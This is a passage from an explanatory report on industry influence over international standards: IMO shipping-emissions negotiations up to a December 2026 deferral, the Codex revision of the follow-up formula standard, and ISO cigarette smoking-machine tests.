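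The Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is open to every member state, does most of the organisation's work on greenhouse-gas rules for ships. It hands detailed drafting to a sub-committee and to working groups, which journalists may not attend.

### How a technical argument becomes a rule

The closest account of industry's part in that drafting is *Inside the Blue Box* (Hendriksen, 2020), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen Business School. Hendriksen sat with the Danish delegation between 2016 and 2018, observed almost 300 hours of meetings and interviewed delegates, chairs and industry representatives. In return for access, he agreed to disguise the speakers and most of the subjects, so readers often cannot tell which rule an episode concerns. The Danish Maritime Fund, a foundation that supports Danish shipping and shipbuilding, paid for the project.

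Hendriksen found that an industry argument changes a rule only after delegates have made several judgements about it. An association first makes an argument that delegates regard as technical, usually one based on experience at sea, published data or calculations, though an appeal to consistency with the IMO's usual wording also works. Delegates decide, often without noticing, whether this kind of argument belongs at the IMO, where most of them see their work as solving engineering problems. If it does, they consider whether the reasoning is sound. The chair and the government delegates then judge how politically sensitive the subject is. If they think it safe to let an industry body shape the text, the chair adds the proposal.

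In October 2018, while the committee was discussing an amendment to an existing rule, an association's representative proposed a different structure. He argued that it would do more for the environment overall, although it would lower the standard for some classes of ship. Governments rejected it in favour of one of their own amendments. In the corridor, a delegate told an industry representative that the idea made technical sense, but that his group of countries could not change its position because of a spoken proposal based on an unsubmitted paper. The group discussed it privately, and later that week its lead country called the proposal very interesting. Other governments spoke in support, and the committee invited the association to submit it in writing. In May 2019 the committee adopted it almost word for word.

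This is strong evidence of influence, because governments already had a preferred amendment and would probably have adopted it if the association had not spoken up. Hendriksen was not at the May meeting, but he checked the sequence of events with delegates from the group. He also found no sign that the group's stronger members had forced the others to change their minds. The delay served a purpose, since a written paper let governments adopt an industry text without appearing to take orders from industry.

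On less sensitive subjects, governments did not insist on a paper. Hendriksen describes an association of equipment makers, which he calls StarGroup. Late one evening, a tired chair let its representative all but dictate changes to a draft. Employees of the representative's firm were advising at least two national delegations in the same room. One European delegate, who worked for a classification society (a private firm that inspects and certifies ships), accepted the changes on condition that another government, an independent expert and the classification societies agreed. StarGroup did not win every point. The independent expert disputed several of its claims, and the delegate of a large Western country preferred to err on the side of the environment when the evidence was unclear.

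Other industry arguments failed. One association submitted a 137-page consultants' report to argue that its members needed more time to comply. Delegates saw it as an attempt to reopen a settled dispute and declined to discuss its contents. In a debate on air pollution, an industry representative appealed to scientific and engineering facts. A government delegate replied that he was a scientist himself and disputed the representative's argument on the facts.

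An association can also benefit from a lack of data. In October 2018 a shipowners' association argued that the IMO's database was too small to justify tighter requirements for certain types of ship. A northern European delegate answered that the data existed but the IMO did not have them, and that withholding data helps anyone who wants to avoid tougher rules. The chair thought the gap should not stop the committee, but few governments agreed, and the committee left the requirements for several ship types unchanged. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, by contrast, staff warned the battery industry that without figures they would have to assume the worst.

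Hendriksen found direct industry influence in 13 separate discussions. Associations changed definitions, test methods and timetables. On ballast water, for example, they persuaded governments to accept computer models in place of some physical measurements. He found no case in which they changed a basic policy goal by taking part in the meetings. But he deliberately left out lobbying of ministries before a meeting, where he thought any influence over the goals would come from. His study therefore does not rule out the kind of influence that worries the campaigners most.

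### Why this broke down on greenhouse gases

In 2016 the IMO agreed to prepare a strategy on greenhouse gases, and many governments sent negotiators from the UN climate talks to London to work on it. These newcomers saw the IMO as another place where states bargain with each other. One told Hendriksen they were almost speechless when they saw dozens of industry representatives taking an active part in the debate.

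The newcomers also argued differently. IMO regulars settled each question separately and expected anyone who objected to give a reason. The climate negotiators held that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so an association gained little by solving one technical problem, because governments might reopen the point to trade it for something else. Ministries gave their delegates strict instructions. Some delegations stopped the talks to consult their capitals, which Hendriksen reports was unheard of at the IMO.

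Engineers could not resolve the main disputes between governments, which were about how deeply to cut emissions and whether developing countries should have lighter duties, as they do under the climate treaties. The IMO has always applied the same rules to every ship, whatever its flag, and regular participants in its meetings pointed out that an owner can move a ship from the German register to the Brazilian one without changing anything on board. Developing countries feared that giving up the principle of lighter duties in shipping would weaken it everywhere else.

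Industry associations adapted by talking about procedure. In the last two weeks before the IMO adopted its initial strategy in April 2018, they seldom spoke, and almost never about the substance. They suggested ways to organise the agreement and keep the talks moving, which suited them because shipowners want one set of rules worldwide. One representative had to ask for the record to show that his association had submitted an analysis, because governments had ignored it.

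Hendriksen attributes the change to a clash of habits and beliefs. A simpler explanation is that greenhouse-gas rules would cost some countries a lot of money, and governments control their delegates more tightly when the costs are high. The evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the newcomers, the public attention and the high stakes all arrived at about the same time. In either case, technical expertise counted for less once governments had fixed their positions.

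### Company employees on national delegations

The accusation of industry capture became prominent with *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), a report by InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate. InfluenceMap accused the International Chamber of Shipping, BIMCO and the World Shipping Council of working together to delay any climate rules until 2023. It also found that 31% of the countries at the environment committee's most recent meeting before the report had business representatives in their delegations. An IMO spokesperson replied that member states choose their own delegations without the secretariat's involvement, according to The Ecologist's *UN shipping climate talks 'captured by industry lobbyists'*.

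Some governments include people from private companies in their delegations to the International Maritime Organization, according to the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International (2018). At the July 2017 meeting of the Marine Environment Protection Committee, eight of the 12 people representing the Marshall Islands worked for International Registries, a private US company that runs the country's ship register. This is an open register, which means that shipowners of any nationality can pay to use the country's flag. Brazil's delegation included five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests. Transparency International said that such delegates could determine their government's position and did not have to declare a conflict of interest.

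Observer numbers were uneven too. At the most recent meetings of the IMO's five committees, trade associations had 312 delegates, labour organisations 101 and civil-society groups 64. Transparency International also objected to the condition that observers must "support the activities of the IMO". A campaign group that criticised the organisation, or disclosed what individual countries had said, risked expulsion. Journalists could not name a speaker in the open sessions without the speaker's consent. These rules make it hard for citizens to find out what their own delegation argued for, and would hide any improper influence.

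Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* concedes that the IMO is not responsible for the people whom governments appoint. Its evidence does not show that company employees changed a government's position, and the Marshall Islands is a poor example of a delegation that followed the industry's wishes on climate. Its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO in person in May 2015 to ask for a target on shipping emissions, and its environment minister, David Paul, pressed for deep cuts in 2018. Ministers handled climate policy themselves, but the registry's employees probably have much more freedom on subjects that ministers do not follow.

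Another episode suggests that the countries with the largest ship registers cannot count on the rest of the IMO to follow them. In October 2018 the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, which together register about 45% of the world's merchant fleet, joined BIMCO, Intertanko and Intercargo in a paper on the IMO's coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel. They argued that fuel safety problems called for "pragmatic" enforcement. One delegate told Hendriksen that other governments saw the paper as another attempt at delay, and one of the countries behind it apologised at the start of its presentation. The limit took effect on time in January 2020.

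### Did the industry cause the delay?

In *Influence and transparency at the IMO* (2020), the maritime researchers Psaraftis and Kontovas, who have experience of the environment committee, tested the charge that the industry had coordinated an effort to slow the climate work. They examined participant lists and more than 10,000 papers submitted to the IMO since 2010. They found no evidence of such an effort, but they called their findings conjectures and acknowledged that intent is nearly impossible to prove, so their study does not refute the charge.

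Psaraftis and Kontovas make a more damaging criticism of InfluenceMap. It marked organisations down for opposing tighter efficiency standards for new ships or for failing to support the European Union's carbon market, so an association with a genuine concern about safety got the same low score as one that wanted delay. They also described the industry as fragmented, and suggested that fragmented influence at the IMO might be one reason for the slow pace. In 2019, for instance, more than 100 shipping companies signed an open letter in favour of speed limits, which environmental groups had been proposing since 2010, while Maersk, BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping opposed them. The committee neither endorsed nor rejected speed limits.

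Psaraftis and Kontovas mainly blame the slow pace on a dispute between governments over whether developing countries should have lighter duties. That dispute was the main reason the IMO suspended talks on a carbon price in 2013, when it was considering 11 proposals. They cite as an example the work plan the committee agreed in October 2018. An early draft used the word "prioritization" of measures, which became "consideration" in the final text. They think the committee weakened the wording to keep the support of countries such as the United States and Saudi Arabia.

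Companies take part through several delegations at once. At the April 2018 meeting, seven of Japan's 45 delegates came from its shipowners' association, and four of Greece's ten came from the Union of Greek Shipowners. The classification society DNV GL had four people in the German delegation, four in the Norwegian and two in that of the classification societies' own association. Psaraftis and Kontovas considered it a serious flaw in the IMO's rules that a single classification society can speak through several delegations in the same debate. Only three governments had submitted more papers than the societies' association.

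Campaigners and academics used the same loose rules. The largest observer delegation at that meeting belonged to the Clean Shipping Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, and none of its 29 members was on the coalition's staff. Five came from University College London, and InfluenceMap also attended under the coalition's name. Other staff of the university have attended as members of a marine engineers' institute, and the list did not show their university affiliation. Psaraftis and Kontovas wanted every delegate to declare their real employer.

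In *Breaking Through*, Prehn (2025) instead concludes from three cases, two of them on greenhouse gases, that the chair is the "single most influential actor in controversial issues". He formerly worked for the industry association Danish Maritime and has taken part in IMO negotiations for about 25 years. The chair decides which options to put before the meeting and when to call for a decision. A chair cannot force through an unpopular text but can sometimes block a widely acceptable one, so the outcome may match no delegation's wishes.

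Prehn argues that consensus at the IMO depends in practice on how many governments support a proposal, and that a majority is not enough for a decision. Governments tend to act only when they see that the alternative is an undesirable status quo or a rule made by some other institution. He attributes the slow progress partly to most member states' concern that environmental rules should not disrupt trade. Shipping companies share this concern, but a government can hold it without having been lobbied. Prehn took part in the negotiations, so he saw them from the inside but had stakes and allies of his own.

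A chair can decide whether an industry association's wording is adopted, as in a small case that Hendriksen recorded. The association wanted to replace "should" with "may" in a set of voluntary guidelines. Several governments objected that this changed the substance, and the chair at first kept "should". After more debate the chair ruled in favour of "may", although by Hendriksen's count most of the governments that had spoken on the point did not regard the change as a mere correction.

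### Pacific islands and their advisers

Small island states have votes, which environmental groups lack, but they have few officials who can spend weeks in London reading papers on marine fuels, so both benefit from working together. The Micronesian Center for Sustainable Transport, a research centre at the University of the South Pacific, has supplied Pacific delegations with analysis, and Opportunity Green, a London-based non-profit, has supported delegations from countries vulnerable to climate change. In his acknowledgements, Prehn thanks the members of two coalitions that wanted stronger rules, one of them made up of Pacific states, and several academics and environmental campaigners.

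The islands' most distinctive proposal was a flat charge on every tonne of greenhouse gas. In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands asked the IMO for a charge starting at $100 a tonne. This revived the idea of carbon pricing at the IMO, where Psaraftis and Kontovas had found very little interest in it only a year or two earlier. By 2025 governments were negotiating how to price emissions, not just whether to discuss a price.

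It is hard to say how much of this the islands and their advisers brought about. The European Union extended its carbon market to shipping in January 2024, which gave owners a reason to prefer a single global charge to several regional ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, which InfluenceMap had accused of leading the opposition, had by then proposed its own levy. Pricing would probably have returned to the agenda without the islands, though perhaps later and with less attention to poor countries. The advisers also had no power over the larger governments, whose votes the islands needed.

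### The vote of April 2025

In 2023 the IMO set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. Its plan for getting there, the Net-Zero Framework, would require large ships to lower their emissions per unit of energy used, and would set two limits for each year from 2028. Ships would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the stricter and looser limits, and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. Ships below the stricter limit could earn credits. The payments would go into a fund to reward clean fuels and help developing countries.

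On 11 April 2025 the environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers voted against it, and the United States had withdrawn from the talks. Several Pacific states abstained because they thought the text too weak. The Pacific islands and the International Chamber of Shipping, which are usually on opposite sides, had both wanted a charge on all emissions, but governments agreed on a compromise that charged ships only for emissions above a limit.

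Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, complained that the industry had been excluded from the negotiations. Intertanko disliked the result and so had an interest in saying this, but the complaint fits what Hendriksen saw in 2018, when governments set the main terms and the associations only commented. Non-state organisations had proposed emissions pricing and studied its effects. They could not choose between the pricing schemes, because that choice depended on which countries would pay and which would receive the money.

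### The adjournment of October 2025

Approval only sent the draft to governments. Adopting it into the relevant treaty annex required the usual two-thirds majority at an extraordinary session in October 2025. In the days before the vote, the US government threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials, and President Donald Trump denounced it as a global tax. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year, and on 17 October governments agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

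Procedure mattered as well as pressure. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, and it let governments support delay without voting against climate rules, which is easier to defend at home. Yet adoption seems to have been in doubt anyway, since the 49 votes against adjournment were well short of two thirds of the 106 cast. Some governments that voted to adjourn might have backed the framework if they had faced that choice, but about 22 would have had to do so for it to pass. Prehn stresses the importance of the chair's control over timing, but it gave little protection against a government that could put its own motion to a vote.

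Shipping companies were on both sides. The International Chamber of Shipping had supported adoption and regretted the delay, while a group of large owners, including the tanker company Frontline and several Greek firms, had publicly expressed grave concerns about the framework. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the European Union and abstained. Their shipowners may well have influenced that decision, but the abstentions did not determine the outcome. If both countries had voted against the motion to delay, it would still have passed by 57 to 51, and three of the 57 would have had to change sides to defeat it. No association could offer a government enough to offset the cost of American trade penalties.

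In April 2026 seven industry groups issued a joint statement supporting the IMO. They have an interest in the organisation because, without a global rule, shipowners face a growing number of regional ones. However, supporting the IMO as the regulator does not commit a company to any particular price on emissions, and the statement could not win back the votes that the framework had lost.

### The second deferral, December 2026

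The extraordinary session, which could have adopted the framework, was due to resume on Friday 4 December 2026, after four days of ordinary committee business. A working group had met beforehand without agreeing on a text, and several delegations had argued that the treaty annex did not allow compulsory payments. On the opening morning, the IMO extended the ordinary committee session through Friday, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The extraordinary session stayed adjourned, and no vote took place.

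The decision surprised few people by then. Most governments still backed the framework's core design, including the two limits and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said governments were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision would make the later work on guidelines and certification harder.

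Governments approved an outline for a new text to replace the framework. The chair of the greenhouse-gas talks had proposed it, which fits Prehn's view of who shapes a result when delegations are stuck. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains how it is weaker than the framework. The outline replaces the framework's two limits with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date, and does not set the size of the cuts. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

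The outline also contains an "invest compliance option", proposed by a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company whose ships missed the limit could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return. One delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this would work, and expected small island states to be the last to benefit because companies would choose profitable projects. Oil-producing governments proposed the option openly, so its inclusion in the text can be explained without hidden corporate influence.

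Campaigners and academics could do little in December beyond advising friendly delegations and explaining the result to the press. Em Fenton of Opportunity Green said that the new proposal lacked the certainty the framework had offered to companies investing in clean fuels. Technical organisations may have more to do if governments agree on the outline's main terms. Someone will then have to decide which investments count, how to measure a fuel's emissions and who certifies the figures. Hendriksen saw associations and classification societies write much of the text on questions like these. One senior industry representative told him that politics tends to recede once the IMO has adopted a rule.

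Governments will return to the text in April 2027. Tonga attached a statement to the draft outline, saying that the outline merely postponed the main fights to the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said that the islands were willing to take the matter elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice. Only states can bring cases there, so the campaigners and academics who helped the islands in London would again have to work through a government.

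## Infant formula standards at the Codex Alimentarius Commission

Company staff sit on national delegations in both food and shipping standard-setting, but researchers have counted them more thoroughly in food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union. Between 2010 and 2023 it revised its standard on follow-up formula, a milk product that companies sell for babies over six months old and for toddlers. Formula makers and breastfeeding campaigners both took part as observers, and each side won some clauses and lost others. Several exporting governments shared the industry's main aims.

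### Why a voluntary standard carries weight

Countries do not have to adopt Codex standards, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make it risky to depart from them. The WTO's agreement on food safety measures refers to Codex by name, and WTO rulings also treat Codex texts as international standards under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021) explains that a government whose rules go further than Codex may have to show that they rest on science and restrict trade no more than necessary. A standard that health officials intended as a minimum level of protection can then work as a maximum. The agreements leave governments some room to follow World Health Organization advice, but a small country cannot be sure of winning a dispute and may not be able to afford one.

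Russ and colleagues searched the WTO's online archive for questions and complaints raised between 1995 and 2019 about restrictions on selling formula. They found 245, none of them in a formal dispute. WTO members put 135 of these to countries applying to join. Most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, which are large exporters of formula and milk powder.

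Thailand's experience suggests that such complaints can work without a lawsuit. In 2015 exporters began questioning a Thai bill to restrict formula marketing. Over 20 months they made 21 interventions, nearly all questioning the bill's scientific basis or its departure from Codex standards. The law Thailand then passed allowed advertising of products for young children, which the bill would have banned, and cut the maximum prison term from three years to one. The sequence suggests that the complaints contributed to these changes, although lobbying inside Thailand could have had the same effect.

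### The revision and the two main observers

Codex adopted its first standard on follow-up formula in 1987. IBFAN (2016) reminded governments that the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, had described such milks as "not necessary" in 1986. New Zealand, a major dairy exporter, proposed a review in 2010 and later led the drafting group with France and Indonesia. The committee on nutrition, which meets in Germany under a German chair, argued over composition and labelling mainly between 2015 and 2019 and settled the preamble in March 2023. The full Commission adopted the new standard that November.

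IBFAN, the International Baby Food Action Network, campaigns against the marketing of formula. It wanted Codex to follow 2016 WHO guidance, which counts any milk marketed for children up to age three as a breastmilk substitute. WHO's 1981 marketing code restricts the promotion of breastmilk substitutes, but governments decide whether to put it into law. IBFAN (2017) proposed moving follow-up formula and toddler drinks into the stricter standard for infant formula, so that one standard would cover all these products from birth to 36 months.

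International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), the formula makers' association, is a federation of 22 mostly national associations. Silva, de Castro and colleagues (2022) found in *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* that Nestlé belonged to all 22, Abbott to 19, Danone to 17 and Mead Johnson to 13. ISDI wanted a separate standard for toddler drinks and opposed classing them as breastmilk substitutes. It also called for flexible limits on ingredients and fewer restrictions on labels.

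The committee rejected IBFAN's plan for a single text. It kept one standard but divided it into two sections, the first on formula for babies aged 6 to 12 months and the second on drinks for children aged one to three, which let it set stricter nutritional rules for the younger group.

### Sweetness and added sugar

Milk naturally contains the sugar lactose, so the dispute was about other sweet ingredients. In 2016 a WHO representative told the committee that 300 to 500 ml of formula a day would supply 20% to 33% of a young child's energy. To stay within WHO's advice on sugar, that amount would have to contain less than 8 g of added sugar. The representative also objected to wording that let manufacturers add sucrose or fructose "if needed". The United States answered that drinks made without milk tend to taste bitter, and that it knew of no scientific basis for excluding these sugars. The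 United States and several industry representatives also argued that regulators could not enforce a rule against sweetness because it is subjective.

The final text, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023), kept the "if needed" exception for babies aged 6 to 12 months, capped at 20% of available carbohydrates. It has no such exception for toddlers' drinks, to which sucrose and fructose "should not be added". Manufacturers also may not add any ingredient to make these drinks taste sweeter. That rule was a clear defeat for ISDI, which had opposed an explicit restriction on sweet-tasting additives.

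The numerical limit on added sugars was a compromise. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and the charity Helen Keller International wanted to limit them to 10% of available carbohydrates, which would be 1.25 g per 100 kcal under the final carbohydrate ceiling of 12.5 g. The standard allows 2.5 g of sugars other than lactose per 100 kcal, or about 3 to 3.5 g in a 200 ml cup, but lets national authorities lower the limit to 1.25 g. A government that adopts the lower limit can defend it at the WTO by citing the Codex standard.

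According to Baby Milk Action, IBFAN's British member, the European Union saw no technical need for flavourings in toddler drinks. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand replied that a ban would put drinks that met the standard at a disadvantage to worse ones. The Codex standard permits vanilla and fruit extracts but lets national authorities prohibit them.

### Labels and cross-promotion

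Cross-promotion means using one product to market a related one. Helen Keller International told the committee in 2016 that many manufacturers put a 1 on infant formula, a 2 on follow-up formula and a 3 on toddler milk. A parent who sees an advertisement for number 3 also learns to recognise number 1, which many countries ban companies from advertising. The WHO has found that only 44 countries clearly restrict the marketing of breastmilk substitutes for children over one.

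In 2018 the nutrition committee agreed to prohibit cross-promotion on the labels of follow-up formula for older infants. The next year Codex's labelling committee reviewed the clause and asked for further work. By then the United States, ISDI and others were arguing that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion and that a ban could create trade barriers. Supporters replied that WHO had defined the term and that a footnote could reproduce the definition, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Forty-first Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2020).

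Australia then proposed different wording. Eleven governments that had supported the ban, including Burkina Faso, Mali, Nepal and Norway, agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise" (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021, *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*).

The draft clause required distinct labels and ended with a ban on cross-promotion. The final version still requires labels that differ in text, images and colours, but it replaces the ban with a rule that the labelling of one product may not refer to another, "including numbers, text, statements, or images of these products". A company that pictures its infant formula on a tin of follow-up formula no longer complies, but the clause does not expressly prevent both tins from carrying the same brand name. WHO's guidance treats near-identical brand names as cross-promotion, so the campaigners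 did lose something. They made a smaller gain because the clause applies to "labelling", which in Codex usage includes promotional material displayed beside the product.

The committee also changed how the standard defines the products. The 1987 text described follow-up formula as a liquid part of the weaning diet. The new text defines formula for babies aged 6 to 12 months as a product "manufactured for use as a breastmilk-substitute", as IBFAN and WHO had wanted. It defines toddler drinks only as part of a varied diet, but a footnote records that some countries regulate them as breastmilk substitutes. The United States opposed the footnote. Russ and colleagues think the footnote is important because a government facing complaints like those made against Thailand could cite it in reply.

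ISDI, the United States, New Zealand and others also wanted the word "formula" or "formulated" in the name of the toddler product. Opponents feared that parents would confuse the product with infant formula. The committee chose names such as "drink for young children with added nutrients", though the standard also accepts other accurate names commonly used in a country.

### Citing the WHO marketing code

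The last dispute was over whether the preamble should mention the WHO code. IBFAN (2019) had circulated a version under which WHO guidance and the Health Assembly's 2016 resolution, cited by number, "shall also" guide countries, with the weaker "may also" in brackets. At the March 2023 session, the United States first argued that the standard needed no preamble, then that one sentence describing its two sections would be enough. It objected that mentioning the code could conflict with trade obligations. As a compromise, it offered to accept a statement that the committee had considered WHO texts.

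The committee adopted all three proposed paragraphs. Governments applying the standard should "take into account" the recommendations in the WHO code, "as per the national/regional context". WHO guidelines and Health Assembly resolutions "may provide further guidance". The preamble does not cite the 2016 resolution by number, so IBFAN got a softer reference than it wanted. Nine countries, including the United States, Argentina and Vietnam, recorded reservations in the report, but these did not prevent consensus.

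The United States and IBFAN could both describe the result as acceptable. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 43rd Session* (2023) recorded that the United States had met its objectives "for the most part", and IBFAN announced the outcome under the headline *Codex puts child health before trade at last* (2023). But when the Commission adopted the whole standard in November, IBFAN accused Codex of approving "wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks". No government opposed adoption.

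### Who attended the nutrition committee

Boatwright and colleagues classified the participants listed in the committee's reports for 2015 to 2019 by employer. National delegations together had about 221 members in an average year. Of these, 37% came from ministries other than health, 28.5% from the food industry, 22% from health ministries and 1% from civil society. The number of food industry delegates grew from 55 to 71 over the period. At least four delegations consisted of a single industry representative. Of the people attending as observers, 71% came from industry and 14% from non-governmental organisations independent of it.

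Silva and colleagues covered a longer period, 2009 to 2019, and counted delegates and observers together. They classed staff of food companies and business associations as private interests, which made up 42% of participants on average (123 of 294). Of the 37 delegations that attended most regularly, 30 included someone from the private sector at least once. Nestlé employees sat on the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations, and Danone employees on the French, Dutch, Thai and Chinese ones.

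These figures depend on how well researchers can identify each delegate's employer. Vietnam listed 11 of its 21 delegates in 2019 without an employer. Boatwright and colleagues searched for them online and identified five as industry staff, which brought the industry's share of the delegation to 57%. Silva and colleagues put it at 35%. But the counts also include other industries, so they overstate the formula makers' presence. The committee deals with subjects such as food supplements and additives as well as formula, and the chewing-gum association attended ten of the eleven sessions that Silva and colleagues studied. Boatwright's and Russ's studies are not fully independent, because three researchers worked on both. Russ's study received funding from Alive & Thrive, a programme that promotes breastfeeding.

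### Did the numbers decide the outcome?

Codex gives each country one vote however many people it sends, so a large industry presence could matter by changing what governments say or by supplying arguments that delegates from other countries adopt. Boatwright and colleagues thought that a delegation's comments tended to reflect whichever group had the most members in it, but they did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

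The share of industry members in a delegation did not always predict its position. By Silva's count, company and business-association staff made up at least three-quarters of the Swiss delegation from 2017 to 2019, yet Switzerland supported the ban on cross-promotion and limits on sugar. It sided with the industry against classing toddler drinks as breastmilk substitutes. The European Union's delegation had no private-sector members in any year, but it opposed the same classification and the term "cross-promotion". The EU is a large exporter of formula, and companies can lobby officials in Brussels without joining the delegation. Burkina Faso and Mali stopped supporting the cross-promotion ban when their delegations consisted of government officials.

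The industry's share of participants also changed little, staying between 37% and 44% throughout Silva's period, while the committee accepted the industry's view on some points and rejected it on others. The share alone cannot explain why ISDI defeated the term "cross-promotion" but lost on sweet taste and the product's name. A better explanation is that ISDI tended to succeed where the United States, the European Union and other exporters agreed with it. On sugar and the name, the EU sided with the health groups. Without ISDI, the exporting governments would probably still have resisted the WHO's definitions, because they were making similar arguments at the WTO.

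By the same test, IBFAN deserves less credit, because others would have defended the code anyway. UNICEF, Nepal, Ecuador and the Philippines also wanted the preamble to cite it, and the Health Assembly had asked Codex in 2016 to fully consider WHO's recommendations. Campaigners did help delegations with few staff. Civil-society representatives sat on the Cambodian, Lao, Nepalese and Tanzanian delegations, and Helen Keller International brought evidence on how companies label formula in Cambodia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania. If fewer such governments had spoken, the chair might have found it easier to leave the code out, but nobody can verify this from the published reports, which omit most of the informal bargaining.

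### The case for industry expertise

ISDI calls itself a partner of Codex and describes its aim as consistent policy based on science. The industry argues that it belongs in the meetings because manufacturers know things about their products that regulators do not. Parts of the standard support this argument. Where scientists lacked enough evidence to set a safe maximum for a nutrient, the committee used guidance levels based partly on a history of apparently safe use, which companies are well placed to document. It also set the level for vitamin C high enough to allow for losses while liquid formula sits on the shelf. Russ and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, accept that it can usefully provide data and technical expertise, but they want this role clearly separated from steering the drafting.

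In the dispute over protein, ISDI argued that 1.65 g per 100 kcal was enough for growth, and wanted a lower minimum to depend on evidence that was "scientifically substantiated" rather than "clinically evaluated". IBFAN objected that this would let manufacturers rely on research they had sponsored. The committee set the minimum at 1.8 g. It allowed levels down to 1.6 g, just below ISDI's figure, in some milk-based formulas for babies aged 6 to 12 months, provided that a national or regional authority assesses them on clinical evidence.

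Governments had other sources of advice, including the European Food Safety Authority and expert meetings convened by FAO and WHO, but independence was sometimes hard to judge. Several exporting countries justified a higher carbohydrate limit with a report involving the Early Nutrition Academy, a non-profit research group. Boatwright and colleagues found that Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula companies had helped to fund it. The industry's claim to unique knowledge is also much weaker on marketing, because delegates could decide whether two tins looked alike without confidential factory data.

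### The standard in national law

The European formula makers' association has asked the EU, which has no comparable legislation, to adopt the new Codex rules for toddler drinks, according to NutraIngredients' *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024). The Philippine Food and Drug Administration notified the WTO in 2024 that it planned to make the standard a compulsory technical regulation. The Philippines was among the governments that had wanted Codex to class toddler drinks as breastmilk substitutes, but the standard leaves that decision to each country.

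## Cigarette test methods at ISO

For decades, tobacco companies faced few opponents in the ISO committee that writes the world's cigarette tests, whereas formula makers at Codex had to argue with health ministries and campaigners. Governments do not run ISO, but they have written its tobacco tests into law. The European Union allows a cigarette to emit at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Its 2014 tobacco directive names the ISO standards for measuring these emissions, so whether a cigarette can legally be sold in the EU depends partly on the ISO test method.

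### What the smoking machine measures

Under ISO 3308, the standard that sets the smoking conditions, a machine draws a 35 ml puff lasting two seconds from a lit cigarette once a minute. The machine leaves open the tiny holes that manufacturers put in many filters, so fresh air dilutes the smoke. A filter pad catches the particles in the smoke. Technicians weigh them, subtract the water and nicotine, and call the remainder tar.

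People smoke differently from the machines used in ISO tests. According to *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), a study by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, smokers often cover the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers and lips, because the holes are where they hold the cigarette. Smokers also need a certain amount of nicotine to maintain their addiction, and they puff harder when the smoke contains less of it (WHO, 2020).

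The effect is largest for cigarettes with many holes. ISO (2014) reports a ventilation level of 76% for L&M One, a brand with a measured tar yield of about 1 mg. Only about 8 ml of a 35 ml puff therefore comes through the burning tobacco, and the rest is air from the holes. A smoker who covers every hole and takes a 55 ml puff draws all of it through the tobacco, more than six times as much. Two such puffs a minute draw 13 times as much through the tobacco as one 35 ml puff a minute with the holes open. The ratio for a whole cigarette will differ, since a cigarette burns down sooner when someone puffs harder.

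Those stronger settings (55 ml, every 30 seconds, all holes blocked) come from a method that Canada's health ministry published in 1999. WHO uses them too. RIVM applied them to every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands and compared the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers and importers had reported. Two Marlboro varieties show the difference, in milligrams per cigarette:

| Cigarette | Tar, ISO | Tar, intense | Nicotine, ISO | Nicotine, intense | Carbon monoxide, ISO | Carbon monoxide, intense |
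|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 | 22 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 10 | 26 |

Marlboro Red has ten times as much tar as Marlboro Prime when measured by the ISO method, and 1.6 times as much when measured by the intense smoking method. Both brands meet the legal limits by the ISO method. Every brand in the Dutch study, including these two, exceeded the tar and carbon monoxide limits by the intense method, even after RIVM allowed for measurement error. Only three brands stayed within the nicotine limit.

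The intense method does not measure a person's intake either, because no machine setting can represent all smokers. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* describes a closer approximation, in which researchers recorded Marlboro smokers' puffs for 36 hours and programmed a machine to copy them. The yields could be at least twice those of the ISO method and were closer to those of the intense one. The recording device may have affected the readings, but the result agrees with RIVM's.

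### How the test reached ISO

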